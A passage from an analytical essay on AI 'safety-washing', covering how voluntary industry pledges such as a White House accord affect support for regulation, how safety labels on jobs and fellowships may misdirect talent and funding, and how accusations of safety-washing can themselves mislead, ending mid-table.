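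The measures varied in how much they required and how many companies joined. In the packaging example, either half or all of the companies promised containers with either 30% or 70% recycled content. Malhotra (2019) later reported the results of the researchers' simulations, which estimated how often the side that wanted regulation would prevail. The third column below is simple arithmetic for the packaging example and assumes that all companies are the same size and that those outside the scheme use no recycled material.

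| Companies taking part | Recycled content promised | Average across the industry | Simulated cases in which the pro-regulation side prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 68% |
| Half | 70% | 35% | Slightly under 68% |
| All | 30% | 30% | 16% |
| All | 70% | 70% | 4% |

When every company makes the weak promise, there is slightly less recycling than when half of them make the strong one, but support for a law falls much more. The industry gets about four-fifths of the political benefit of the strongest scheme (52 of 64 percentage points) with less than half of the recycled content. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

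His word "greenwashing" may be too strong for what the experiments tested. Participants knew how much the companies were promising, and a promise of 30% recycled content lowered their support for strict rules even though nobody had exaggerated it. A weak promise can apparently prevent a law without misleading anyone, so a fall in support after a voluntary measure doesn't show that the companies were greenwashing. The percentages also come from simulations, so they don't measure the share of people who changed their minds or of real bills that failed.

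By contrast, another pair of studies, in Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), found that support for a law could increase after companies announced changes in areas such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. The effect depended on people's politics. One explanation Dana and Nadler considered is that people take a company's announcement as a sign of a problem that needs regulating.

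Both results could be right, because the two teams asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about strict rules that went beyond what the companies had promised, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring everyone to adopt the practice the companies had announced. A voluntary measure may therefore make it easier to pass a law that requires the same thing and harder to pass a stricter one. Neither team set out to test this combination, but it is a useful prediction for AI.

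### What people think about regulating AI

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with AI companies, but two surveys come fairly close. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of Americans, hypothesized that people who trust AI companies want less regulation. The link between trust and support for stronger rules was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for perceived risk. This fits the idea that trust reduces support for regulation by making AI seem less dangerous. But the survey can't show which comes first, since people who already think AI is harmless may trust the companies for that reason.

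*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered seven countries. Trust in technology firms was not significantly associated with support for AI regulation, but people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. When respondents chose between hypothetical sets of rules, on average they preferred rules made by governments to rules made by companies, but Brazilians slightly preferred company rules, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

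Americans don't seem easily reassured by what AI companies propose. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a poll of US adults, 43% said the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Only 9% said the rules were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15% thought the two motives were equal. The other third didn't know enough to judge. They may be the easiest to reassure, though the poll didn't test this.

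### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is close to the kind of measure Malhotra and colleagues found most effective at weakening support for laws. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI on the same day as the order that renamed AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, it is one page long. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

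The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a post in which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to these controls, and that this "should give people more confidence" in the technology. Whether it should depends on details the accord leaves open. Business Standard points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a lenient evaluator for a week, rather than a demanding one with full access.

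The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A commenter on Vaintrob's post who had studied the fair trade movement saw a danger in this. When major companies got involved in fair trade, the commenter wrote, existing standards seemed to weaken and undemanding certification schemes multiplied. The commenter called this weak evidence about AI and thought that, on balance, AI developers need to be involved in safety decisions.

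Oversight by a committee can also either help or hurt. *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point* discusses the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's decisions about removing posts. The board may make Meta's promises more believable by protecting executives from the political cost of keeping them. It may also protect executives from pressure they ought to feel. Some scholars have called such arrangements "pre-emptive self-regulation" that holds back industry-wide rules.

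The accord's signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. That is weaker than the 2023 White House commitments, which companies said they intended to keep until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues found that companies had publicly documented only about half of the steps the researchers looked for. Their paper also lists several other voluntary schemes from the same period, including codes drawn up by Canada and the G7.

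The Trump administration may have preferred a voluntary accord because it already didn't want binding rules, though critics might see the accord as proof that voluntary promises make governments complacent. Trump had already said that the United States shouldn't "stifle" AI, and his administration presents AI development as a race with China. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

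### Laws that passed anyway

Legislators passed several AI laws after 2023, which suggests that voluntary promises do not reliably make them complacent. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which left states free to legislate. California passed SB 53 in 2025, New York passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026. In Europe, the AI Act gave the European Commission power from August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Eight states sued OpenAI two weeks after the accord, although they must have begun preparing their cases before anyone signed it.

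The content of California's AI legislation fits the combined prediction better than the simple story about complacency. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict law that mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as several had already voluntarily promised to do. New York then rewrote most of its own law along the same lines.

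Other explanations fit these events at least as well. Technology companies and investors lobbied hard against SB 1047, and SB 53 came after another year of negotiation. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, was an early backer of a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. A company with the money to oppose regulation this way doesn't need to make anyone complacent. Delays can also have more mundane causes. When the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, one of its reasons was that the technical standards weren't ready.

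In his veto message, Newsom wrote that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A binding law, like a promise, can reassure people more than it should, and a politician can cite that danger as a reason to reject a law.

Developers have sometimes asked for binding rules themselves. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. It is hard to accuse a company of trying to prevent regulation when it supports a bill that becomes law. But Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute noticed that OpenAI's requests always came with a qualifier, such as a threshold that excluded the products it was already selling. She believes that companies know regulation is probably inevitable and support certain measures to head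 off bolder ones. If she is right, supporting a narrow law could have the same effect as a voluntary promise. SB 53 would be a good example only if a stricter bill could otherwise have passed, and the 2024 veto suggests that would have been difficult.

All of this makes it plausible that voluntary promises weaken support for strict rules on AI, but it doesn't show that misleading promises do so any more than accurate ones. To test this, researchers could give one group an accurate summary of the White House accord, a second group an exaggerated summary in which auditors approve every model before release, and a third group nothing. Suppose support for mandatory licences was then 70% in the group given nothing, 64% in the group given the accurate summary and 55% in the group given the exaggerated one. The promise itself would account for 6 points of the fall, and the exaggeration for the other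 9.

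## Misdirected talent and funding

Misleading safety claims can also divert people and money from reducing risk. A software engineer who wants to help prevent an AI catastrophe usually can't tell from a job advertisement whether the project would do that. Most donors have the same problem, because they would have to understand the research and know what would happen without their money. Both rely on signs that are easier to judge, such as the word "safety" in a job title, a well-known mentor or a company's reputation for being careful. Relying on these signs is sensible if they are mostly accurate, but otherwise people may give years of work or a large donation to a project they would have avoided had they known more.

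### Counting the loss

The loss is the difference between what people achieved and what they would have achieved otherwise, and it counts only if the "safety" label caused it. An engineer who would have taken the job for its salary, whatever its title, hasn't been diverted by the label.

Suppose ten researchers join a developer because it advertises their jobs as safety research. Without the label, five would have worked for a non-profit, where each would have prevented 10 serious harms a year. Three would have written ordinary software, and two would have done capabilities work for another developer, causing 5 harms each. The table shows how the yearly number of harms prevented changes, depending on what the advertised job really does. (All the numbers are invented.)

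| What they would otherwise have done | Researchers | Change if each job prevents 3 harms | Change if each job prevents none | Change if each job causes 2 harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research at the non-profit | 5 | −35 | −50 | −60 |
| Ordinary software | 3 | +9 | 0 | −6 |
| Capabilities work elsewhere | 2 | +16 | +10 | +6 |
| Total | 10 | −10 | −40 | −60 |

In the first case, the mislabelled jobs prevent 30 harms a year. Without the label, the researchers would have prevented 40, so the label means 10 fewer harms are prevented. The result depends on what the researchers would otherwise have done. If four of the ten would have gone to the non-profit and four into ordinary software, the label would not change the total.

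Employers also replace researchers who leave. If the non-profit fills its five empty posts with people who would otherwise have done nothing for safety, and each prevents 8 harms, the replacements prevent 40 harms. The other developer would presumably replace its two researchers too, so 10 of the avoided harms would happen after all. Overall, 20 more harms would be prevented than without the label. A misleading advertisement can therefore leave the world safer, although the researchers who answered it could still reasonably complain that it misled them.

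A developer usually pays its researchers out of its own funds, but grant money given to one project is no longer available for another. If a foundation gives $1 million to a mislabelled project and would otherwise have funded one that prevents 50 harms, the result is 50 more harms, unless the mislabelled project does some good or another donor funds the other project.

### A small field with unclear edges

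AI safety is a small enough field for a few hundred career decisions to matter. Stephen McAleese estimated on LessWrong in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on related work such as policy. He listed organizations he considered part of the field and estimated how many relevant staff each had. This method is reasonable, but it depends partly on which work is labeled as safety research. Teams that wrongly use the label could inflate the total, and it could easily miss university researchers who work on safety problems under another name.

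Funding is harder to add up, since developers don't generally publish comparable safety budgets. Individual programmes give some idea of the scale. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research in 21 areas it specified. That July, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on getting advanced AI systems to behave as people intend. These sums can't simply be added, because funders use different definitions and some contribute to one another's programmes.

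Anthropic's fellowship is on a similar scale, with more than 200 fellows since early 2025, according to the company. At the current American rate, a fellow receives about $65,000 over four months, plus about $60,000 for computing power. Two hundred fellowships at that rate would cost around $25 million, not counting the mentors' time. The company itself decides which projects count as safety research.

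The share of safety researchers who work for frontier developers depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Suppose developers employ 40 people who study how to control future systems and 60 who work to stop today's chatbots from giving harmful answers, while 500 safety researchers work elsewhere. Developers then employ 7% of the field if only the first group counts, and 17% if both do. Calculating a firm percentage would require staff lists sorted by what people do, which companies don't publish.

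The fellowship shows how quickly one company can recruit. Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined it to work full-time on safety. If all 200 fellows joined at that rate, Anthropic would gain about 70 people, more than a tenth of McAleese's estimate of the number working on technical safety. Some of them may already be in his count, and others might never have entered the field without the fellowship.

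### Choosing what looks like safety work

People can make bad choices by relying on the "AI safety" label, even when nobody has misled them. A commenter on Scholl's 2022 post about safety-washing described leaving a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament. The commenter had been trying to "do something which looks like contributing to AI safety", with only a weak idea of how the work would lead to safer AI. The commenter was horrified that most of the people they spoke to in AI policy seemed to be making similar mistakes.

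Many of these people justified their work by its indirect benefits, saying it built up the field, encouraged better norms or put them in a position to have influence later. The commenter accepted that such benefits are real, but thought people should be very sceptical of work whose direct effects aren't promising.

One reply argued that this scepticism goes too far, because indirect effects are often very large. It gave the example of a billionaire who had started a cryptocurrency exchange and was then funding AI safety research. If this meant FTX, as seems likely, the example ended up supporting the commenter's caution, because the exchange and its charitable fund collapsed in November 2022. The reply's better point was that anyone can work out that plastic straws are a tiny part of an environmental problem, whereas cooperation between governments could make a large difference to AI. The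 Parliament was working on the European AI Act at around that time, so a trainee there could have been useful despite having chosen the job for a poor reason.

Someone considering the Anthropic fellowship in 2025 described a related temptation. They felt a strong urge to do work that others would respect, but were inclined to think that all their own ideas for short-term safety research would do more harm than good. They worried that the people who go ahead with such research tend to be those who haven't noticed the harm. A simple calculation gives this worry some support. If ten people consider a harmful project and each has an independent 20% chance of overlooking the harm, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will go ahead (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the project is useful, however, the people who hold back are mistaken.

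### What Anthropic calls its fellows

In the August 2025 dispute over whether two papers from the fellowship counted as safety work, one participant was more concerned about recruitment. The participant argued that applicants to a programme advertised as AI safety would want to know in advance if some projects weren't safety work, because otherwise they might unexpectedly have to decide whether to refuse one.

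Anthropic has since changed how it describes the programme. In early 2026, it presented the programme as a way "to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent", and looked for people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks. In March, it was still advertising for an "AI Safety Fellow". By early summer, it had expanded the programme to five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. The stated purpose was now to foster "AI research and engineering talent".

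Some of the new projects are openly about capabilities. Anthropic's June posting for reinforcement learning fellows listed building training environments to make Claude better at tasks in a fellow's own area of expertise, as well as environments for safety-related tasks. Its posting for the safety workstream listed different mentors and subjects such as scalable oversight and interpretability. Applicants could see the difference by reading both, but Anthropic considered them for every workstream by default, so those drawn by safety had to state that preference clearly.

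In June, Constellation, Anthropic's recruiting partner, already supported the fellows working on safety and security, while Anthropic itself supported those on "capabilities-focused projects". All applicants still used the same portal, though Anthropic said it was working to separate the applications.

Anthropic appears to have separated applications for the ML Systems and Reinforcement Learning workstreams from those for its safety fellowships. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a posting for January 2027 that covers only those two workstreams, tells people to apply there and doesn't mention Constellation. This is a job site's copy, so it is weaker evidence than an announcement by Anthropic. The company's main programme page still has "for AI safety research" in its title, and the research areas it describes fit that title. With separate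 applications, the title would no longer cover the capabilities projects.

Other websites can keep using the old label. A jobs board for AI safety careers has carried Anthropic's advertisement for the systems and performance workstream, whose January projects include simulating AI chip workloads on ordinary processors. USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, lists the tracks together in *apply today anthropic fellows program* and tells students that the main requirements are Python skills and an interest in Anthropic's mission of reducing potentially catastrophic consequences of AI. A student could easily conclude that every track is mainly about preventing catastrophes. Neither the jobs board nor the university had any obvious reason to mislead anyone, and Anthropic's own description was clear.

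### Whether to join a frontier developer

An accurate job title doesn't settle the harder question of whether people worried about AI should work for a company that builds it. Joe Carlsmith explained his answer at length in late 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy after almost seven years to help Anthropic design Claude's character and the document that describes how Claude should behave. He took the job even though he thinks the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in this.

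He went mainly because he thought he might do more good there than anywhere else. He admitted a strong argument against the importance of his particular job, since most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, however well written. He answered that a system could also cause a catastrophe by following bad instructions, that the content of the instructions affects other risks, such as misuse by people seeking power, and that his background suited him to the work. He also wanted to see from the inside how companies make the decisions he had been writing about.

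The usual arguments for joining a frontier developer are influence and access. Carlsmith thinks these companies are unusually well placed to set an example in testing for danger, publish convincing evidence of it and support suitable regulation. Staff can also get their safety methods into products. Anthropic says one fellow's technique for blocking new kinds of attack after seeing only a few examples became a key part of the safeguards on its models. But fellows work mostly with open-source models and public interfaces, which researchers elsewhere can also use if they have the money. The advantage for fellows is more likely to be funding, mentors and the chance that someone at Anthropic will adopt their results.

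The most serious argument against joining an AI lab is that safety researchers make dangerous systems arrive sooner. A critic on the EA Forum argued in 2025 that the people who later founded Anthropic had done this at OpenAI by scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3. The critic guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and pointed out that Google's executives declined to invest heavily in language models until ChatGPT came out. The critic also acknowledged that other people at OpenAI pushed for scaling, and described the post as "not a balanced analysis". When Christiano and his main critic discussed the effect of releasing ChatGPT, they disagreed over a matter of weeks, so the size of the harm depends greatly on which decision one is judging.

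Carlsmith believes Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also doesn't think the question settles whether he should work there, since a person can reduce the harm done by a harmful organization. This seems right in principle. A safety engineer at a dangerous chemical plant may save lives even if the plant should never have opened. But the argument holds only if the engineer's presence doesn't help the plant stay open, which is why critics care about reputation.

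When a respected researcher joins a developer, other people may trust the company too much as a result. Carlsmith wrote his post partly to prevent this. He wrote that he feels better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some competitors', but doesn't endorse everything it has done and would probably favour more regulation. People who hear only that he joined Anthropic will miss these reservations and may follow him there. If nine people join because a tenth did, an outsider sees ten apparent votes of confidence in the company, but only one person has examined the case for working there.

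Critics also worry that employees will say less in public, or will come to share their employer's views. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic beforehand that he would need approval only for writing about his work there. He can write about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He still intends to keep the communications staff informed. To protect his judgment, he plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company and to keep his finances comfortable enough that he could leave. These precautions are useful, but he acknowledges that social pressure and shares in the company could still affect him.

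Carlsmith more or less concedes that too many safety researchers may already be at Anthropic. They could come to think more alike, become less willing to criticize the company, and be less useful than they would be in governments or non-profits. Some people think they should instead focus on restraining AI development from outside. Carlsmith supports restraint, but thinks somebody must also work out how to make the systems safe, and that people inside companies can help with both.

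Readers can't calculate from his ten-page post whether his move was a loss, because it leaves out the most important comparison. He says that much of his uncertainty is about what he might have achieved elsewhere, and he understandably chose not to discuss those alternatives publicly.

### Advice from 80,000 Hours

Many people facing this decision consult 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a jobs board. Its published advice has been that working at a leading AI company could be the best option for some readers, but that some roles could be very harmful, so people need to look closely at the role.

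In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. He no longer trusted the company and thought listing its jobs gave it undeserved credibility. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing extreme risks. The board had stopped listing OpenAI jobs that were only loosely related to safety, but it kept those that dealt directly with safety or security. Barnes said a listing wasn't meant as an endorsement.

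Judging each job separately is a sensible policy, because a company with bad priorities may still have a useful vacancy. But many readers use the board because they can't judge the jobs themselves, and they may take a listing as a recommendation of the employer even if 80,000 Hours doesn't intend it as one. The critic of Anthropic's founders complained in 2025 that 80,000 Hours was still recommending the company to talented engineers despite its commercial and military work. Removing every developer from the board would also do harm if the people who then stayed away were the ones most likely to object to a dangerous release. 80,000 Hours could reduce the misunderstanding by stating beside each listing what it expects the job to achieve and how confident it is.

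### Measuring the effect of a label

No known study measures how much talent or money has shifted because of mislabelling. The trainee's account and the disputes over fellowships make it plausible that some people have chosen badly, but a few anecdotes can't show how common this is or what the field has lost.

Researchers could start by advertising the same reinforcement learning job to two groups of qualified engineers, as "AI Safety Fellow" to one group and "AI Research Fellow" to the other, and comparing how many apply. If 40% of the first group and 25% of the second applied, the label would account for the difference of 15 percentage points. The researchers would then have to ask applicants what they would do if they didn't get the job, and follow them for several years to find out what they did.

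Anthropic may already have some of the data. It changed the fellowship's title and description during 2026, and its application form asked which workstreams applicants preferred. It could compare applicants from before and after the change, though publicity and the new workstreams would also have affected who applied. It could also follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. If most of them went on to safety research elsewhere, the fellowship is probably drawing people away from other safety work, but if most returned to ordinary software jobs, it is more likely to be adding researchers to the field.

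Foundations could publish a list of the projects they nearly funded and what they expected each to achieve. Five years later, independent reviewers could compare those projects with the ones the foundations chose. The reviewers would need to judge the work without seeing how its authors had labelled it, or the labels could mislead them as they did the donors.

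## Accusations of safety-washing and the cost of cynicism

People who accuse a company of safety-washing can overstate their evidence, just as companies can. They may also gain from doing so, since a rival wants the company's customers, a newsletter writer wants subscribers, and a politician wants attention before an election. Few of them risk much, because a company can hardly ever prove that it was sincere.

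Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that people may also criticize AI to hide their own responsibility for how it behaves. For example, someone who complains that chatbots flatter people may also rate flattering answers higher.

### Hollow work and exaggerated warnings

Critics often confuse two charges against AI developers. One is that a company's safety work is hollow, which usually implies that its models are more dangerous than the public thinks. The other is that its warnings about AI are a ploy for publicity or favourable rules, which often implies that the models are less dangerous than the company says.

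A critic who accuses an AI company of both hyping the danger of its models and doing too little about it has to explain how dangerous the models are. A company that does little about a mostly hyped danger has neglected very little, while warnings about a real danger are useful whatever the motive. Some evidence supports one charge and undermines the other. A private email in which an executive admits being terrified of the next model would make thin safety work look worse, but it would also suggest that the company's public warnings are sincere.

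A careful critic can make these charges together without contradiction. A company might exaggerate future catastrophes while neglecting the harm its chatbot does now. It might also issue accurate warnings and use them to win rules that hurt its rivals.

| Charge | What it assumes about the danger | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety work is hollow | Usually that it is real | The company skips tests or ignores bad results | It holds back a profitable model after a bad result |
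| The warnings exaggerate | That it is small | Staff privately consider the models harmless | Staff are more worried in private than in public |
| The company uses true warnings to win favourable rules | That it is real | It lobbies for rules that mainly burden rivals | It supports rules that cost it more than its rivals |

The word "safety-washing" fits the first charge better, because a company that calls its own model dangerous may make itself look conscientious but doesn't make the model look safe.

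### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on enormous amounts of data, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

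According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Coxon considered Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure to compete.

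He also rejected the idea that the warnings were a "marketing stunt". Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear privately. If so, they have been understating their worries in public rather than exaggerating them. This is one man's account of private conversations. He had little reason to make people he was criticizing look sincere, although their fear supports his case for slowing down.

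Some of his colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another employee, said that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead, according to ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA tras dimisión* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

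Hubinger's post does not look like safety-washing, because a company that wanted to exaggerate its progress would be unlikely to let its head of alignment science announce that it had no plan.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, but not to halt training. He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to letting in outside evaluators. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had long advocated regulation, even when people accused it of hype or of regulatory capture (getting regulators to serve the industry they regulate).

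Both charges soon appeared in one article, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026). Legum called Amodei's solutions "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its models. (Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training that summer, though only for several weeks.) He also reported venture capitalist Roger McNamee's theory that Anthropic and OpenAI were panicking about cheaper rivals just before their planned share sales, and wanted the government to ban open-source competitors in the name of safety.

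A toothless plan would be a poor way to ban anything. But McNamee could be partly right if the plan restricts other companies much more than Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and measures to stop companies from training models on a competitor's output without permission. These would hurt the Chinese developers behind many of the cheaper models. However, they are not a ban on open-source AI, and Amodei may want them for the reason he gives, to stop China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown.

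Elon Musk's reaction shows how little a person can lose by making an accusation. According to Legum, he called Coxon's resignation part of a "psy op", but quickly changed his tone, more or less agreeing that AI had a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction and endorsing Amodei's call. Musk's company both competes with Anthropic and sells it computing power, so a cynic could find a selfish motive for either position.

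When the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, said their calls for caution seemed designed to please investors. He also thought they could use safety as a "moat" to keep out smaller competitors. Anthropic did have a reason to court investors, since it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a share offering, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The investor explanation fits OpenAI less well, because on 11 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year and cited everything happening with AI safety. He may have had other reasons, but a company that talks about danger mainly to sell shares would be unlikely to postpone the sale over safety.

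Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made a complaint that is easier to check. He said the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that agency and were instead promising to choose their own evaluators. Stosz now works for one such evaluator, so he has a stake too. In reply, Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include testing, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. That partly answers the complaint that Amodei's plan lacked enforcement, though Congress would still have to pass the legislation.

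Two former OpenAI employees criticized the companies for nearly opposite reasons. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as the military use of AI, which already kills people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had advised Coxon before he resigned, fears extinction but thinks the companies' talk about it uses up the political will to prevent it. If a company responded to Shoker by talking less about extinction, it would probably alarm Kokotajlo.

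### Sincere and commercially useful

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks AI companies can be both sincere and self-interested about safety. He told Tom's Hardware that many of these views are "very genuinely held". But he also considers the companies vulnerable, because they have spent huge sums and cheaper models are catching up. A Mozilla report that September estimated that the best open models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke of King's College London found the timing of the calls for a slowdown very suspicious, and concluded that the companies had both safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety".

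Von Thun mainly objects to letting the companies form a "safety cartel", in which they decide what counts as an acceptable risk and who may compete. This objection would stand even if every executive were sincere, because a sincere executive can still write a rule that happens to exclude smaller competitors, and may find it especially easy to believe the rule is necessary.

The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, likewise takes Amodei's worries at face value, because he can find weaknesses in the plan without rejecting them. This is usually the better approach, since a critic can show that a rule would favour Anthropic by working out what it would cost each company, but can only guess how Amodei feels about it.

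### A bludgeon, and ethics bashing

A commenter on Vaintrob's 2023 post fully expected companies to safety-wash, since it is always cheaper to advertise a virtue than to have it. But he worried that people would use the term "as a bludgeon" against anyone who disagreed with their preferred approach to safety. Vaintrob thought this was a good point and said she didn't want more bludgeons, but she doubted that people know the right approach to climate change or humane farming quite as well as he implied.

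Something similar had already happened to the word "ethics". Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argues that some critics who condemned technology companies for ethics washing fell into "ethics bashing". They had seen companies use ethics boards and voluntary schemes as cover, and came to treat ethics as nothing more than those boards and schemes. Bietti wants to keep moral philosophy as a way of asking whether any given practice is right. A philosopher can ask whether a company should build a product at all, which a public relations department would not do.

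In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, Tafani comes close to a blanket verdict, writing that without artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), work on fairness and value alignment "cannot be anything more than cargo cult ethics and ethics washing". Part of the worry is reasonable, since voluntary measures can weaken support for laws. But suppose a bank tests its lending model for fairness, finds that it rejects women twice as often as equally creditworthy men, and fixes it. The women who now get loans are better off, and dismissing all such work in advance ignores that benefit.

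### Specific charges and a sweeping verdict

The November 2025 critique on the EA Forum accuses Anthropic of going back on an assurance that it wouldn't push the frontier of capabilities. It also alleges that the company put secret clauses in severance agreements to stop former staff from criticizing it, weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy without saying so plainly, and lobbied against the stronger parts of AI safety bills. Readers can check these charges, but the critique draws a very broad conclusion from them, that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes.

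One commenter agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and found it useful to have the evidence in one place. But he thought the critic's verdict was too vague, because it left unclear whether Anthropic was less trustworthy than other AI developers, companies in general or people in general. He wanted the critic to state a standard and judge the company by it, and to consider that leaders sometimes change their minds for good reasons. He disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares.

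The author replied that a short verdict on a system with many parts can still be accurate, and asked readers to point out any specific errors. The commenter had also criticized some of the author's unrelated posts and wondered whether his being Russian made him quick to assume bad faith. Another participant objected that the real question was whether to expect Anthropic to keep its promises when it has a reason to break them, and that neither intent nor nationality was relevant to it.

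The promise about the frontier shows why the details matter. A comment quoted in the critique gives six possible explanations:

- Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern read too much into what Amodei said.
- He expressed himself badly.
- He meant it at the time and later changed his mind.
- He chose vague words to reassure an important investor without committing himself.
- He lied.
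- He was deceiving himself.

The commenter argued that nearly all of these explanations, even bad communication, are reasons to be more sceptical of Amodei's other assurances. An investor or job applicant can sensibly draw that conclusion without working out which explanation is true.

### When good conduct earns nothing

If critics respond to good and bad conduct in the same way, a company gains no reputation by behaving well. In the earlier example of a delayed release, a developer gained 10 if its audience believed it was careful and 4 if the audience believed it was careless, and a careful developer lost 2 by delaying. Suppose critics persuade four-fifths of the audience that every delay is a publicity stunt. The careful developer then gains an average of 5.2 (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4), loses 2 from the delay and ends up with 3.2, which is less than the 4 it would have had by releasing the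 model on time.

A good deal of scepticism would do no harm here, because a developer gains from the delay as long as more than a third of the audience accepts it as evidence of care. Some developers would delay even at a loss, because the law required it or because they cared about the danger.

Amodei's case for Anthropic's existence depends on people noticing good conduct. He wants a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's responsible practices because these attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He isn't neutral, since his theory implies that people should reward Anthropic. A company can also attract recruits with a practice that only looks responsible, so the race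 needs critics who can tell the difference.

### Companies that fall silent

Punishing exaggeration can also make companies say less. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, modelled a company that may publish good news about its environmental record and leave out the bad, and an activist who may investigate and penalize it for doing so. They found that more pressure from activists discourages greenwashing but leads some companies to disclose less. Silence can be attractive because outsiders don't know whether a silent company is hiding bad results or has none to report.

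An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose it has one good test result and one bad one, and that critics have a 40% chance of catching it if it publishes only the good one, which would cost it 10. (The payoffs are invented.)

| What the developer publishes | Payoff with no critics | Payoff if critics punish selective publication |
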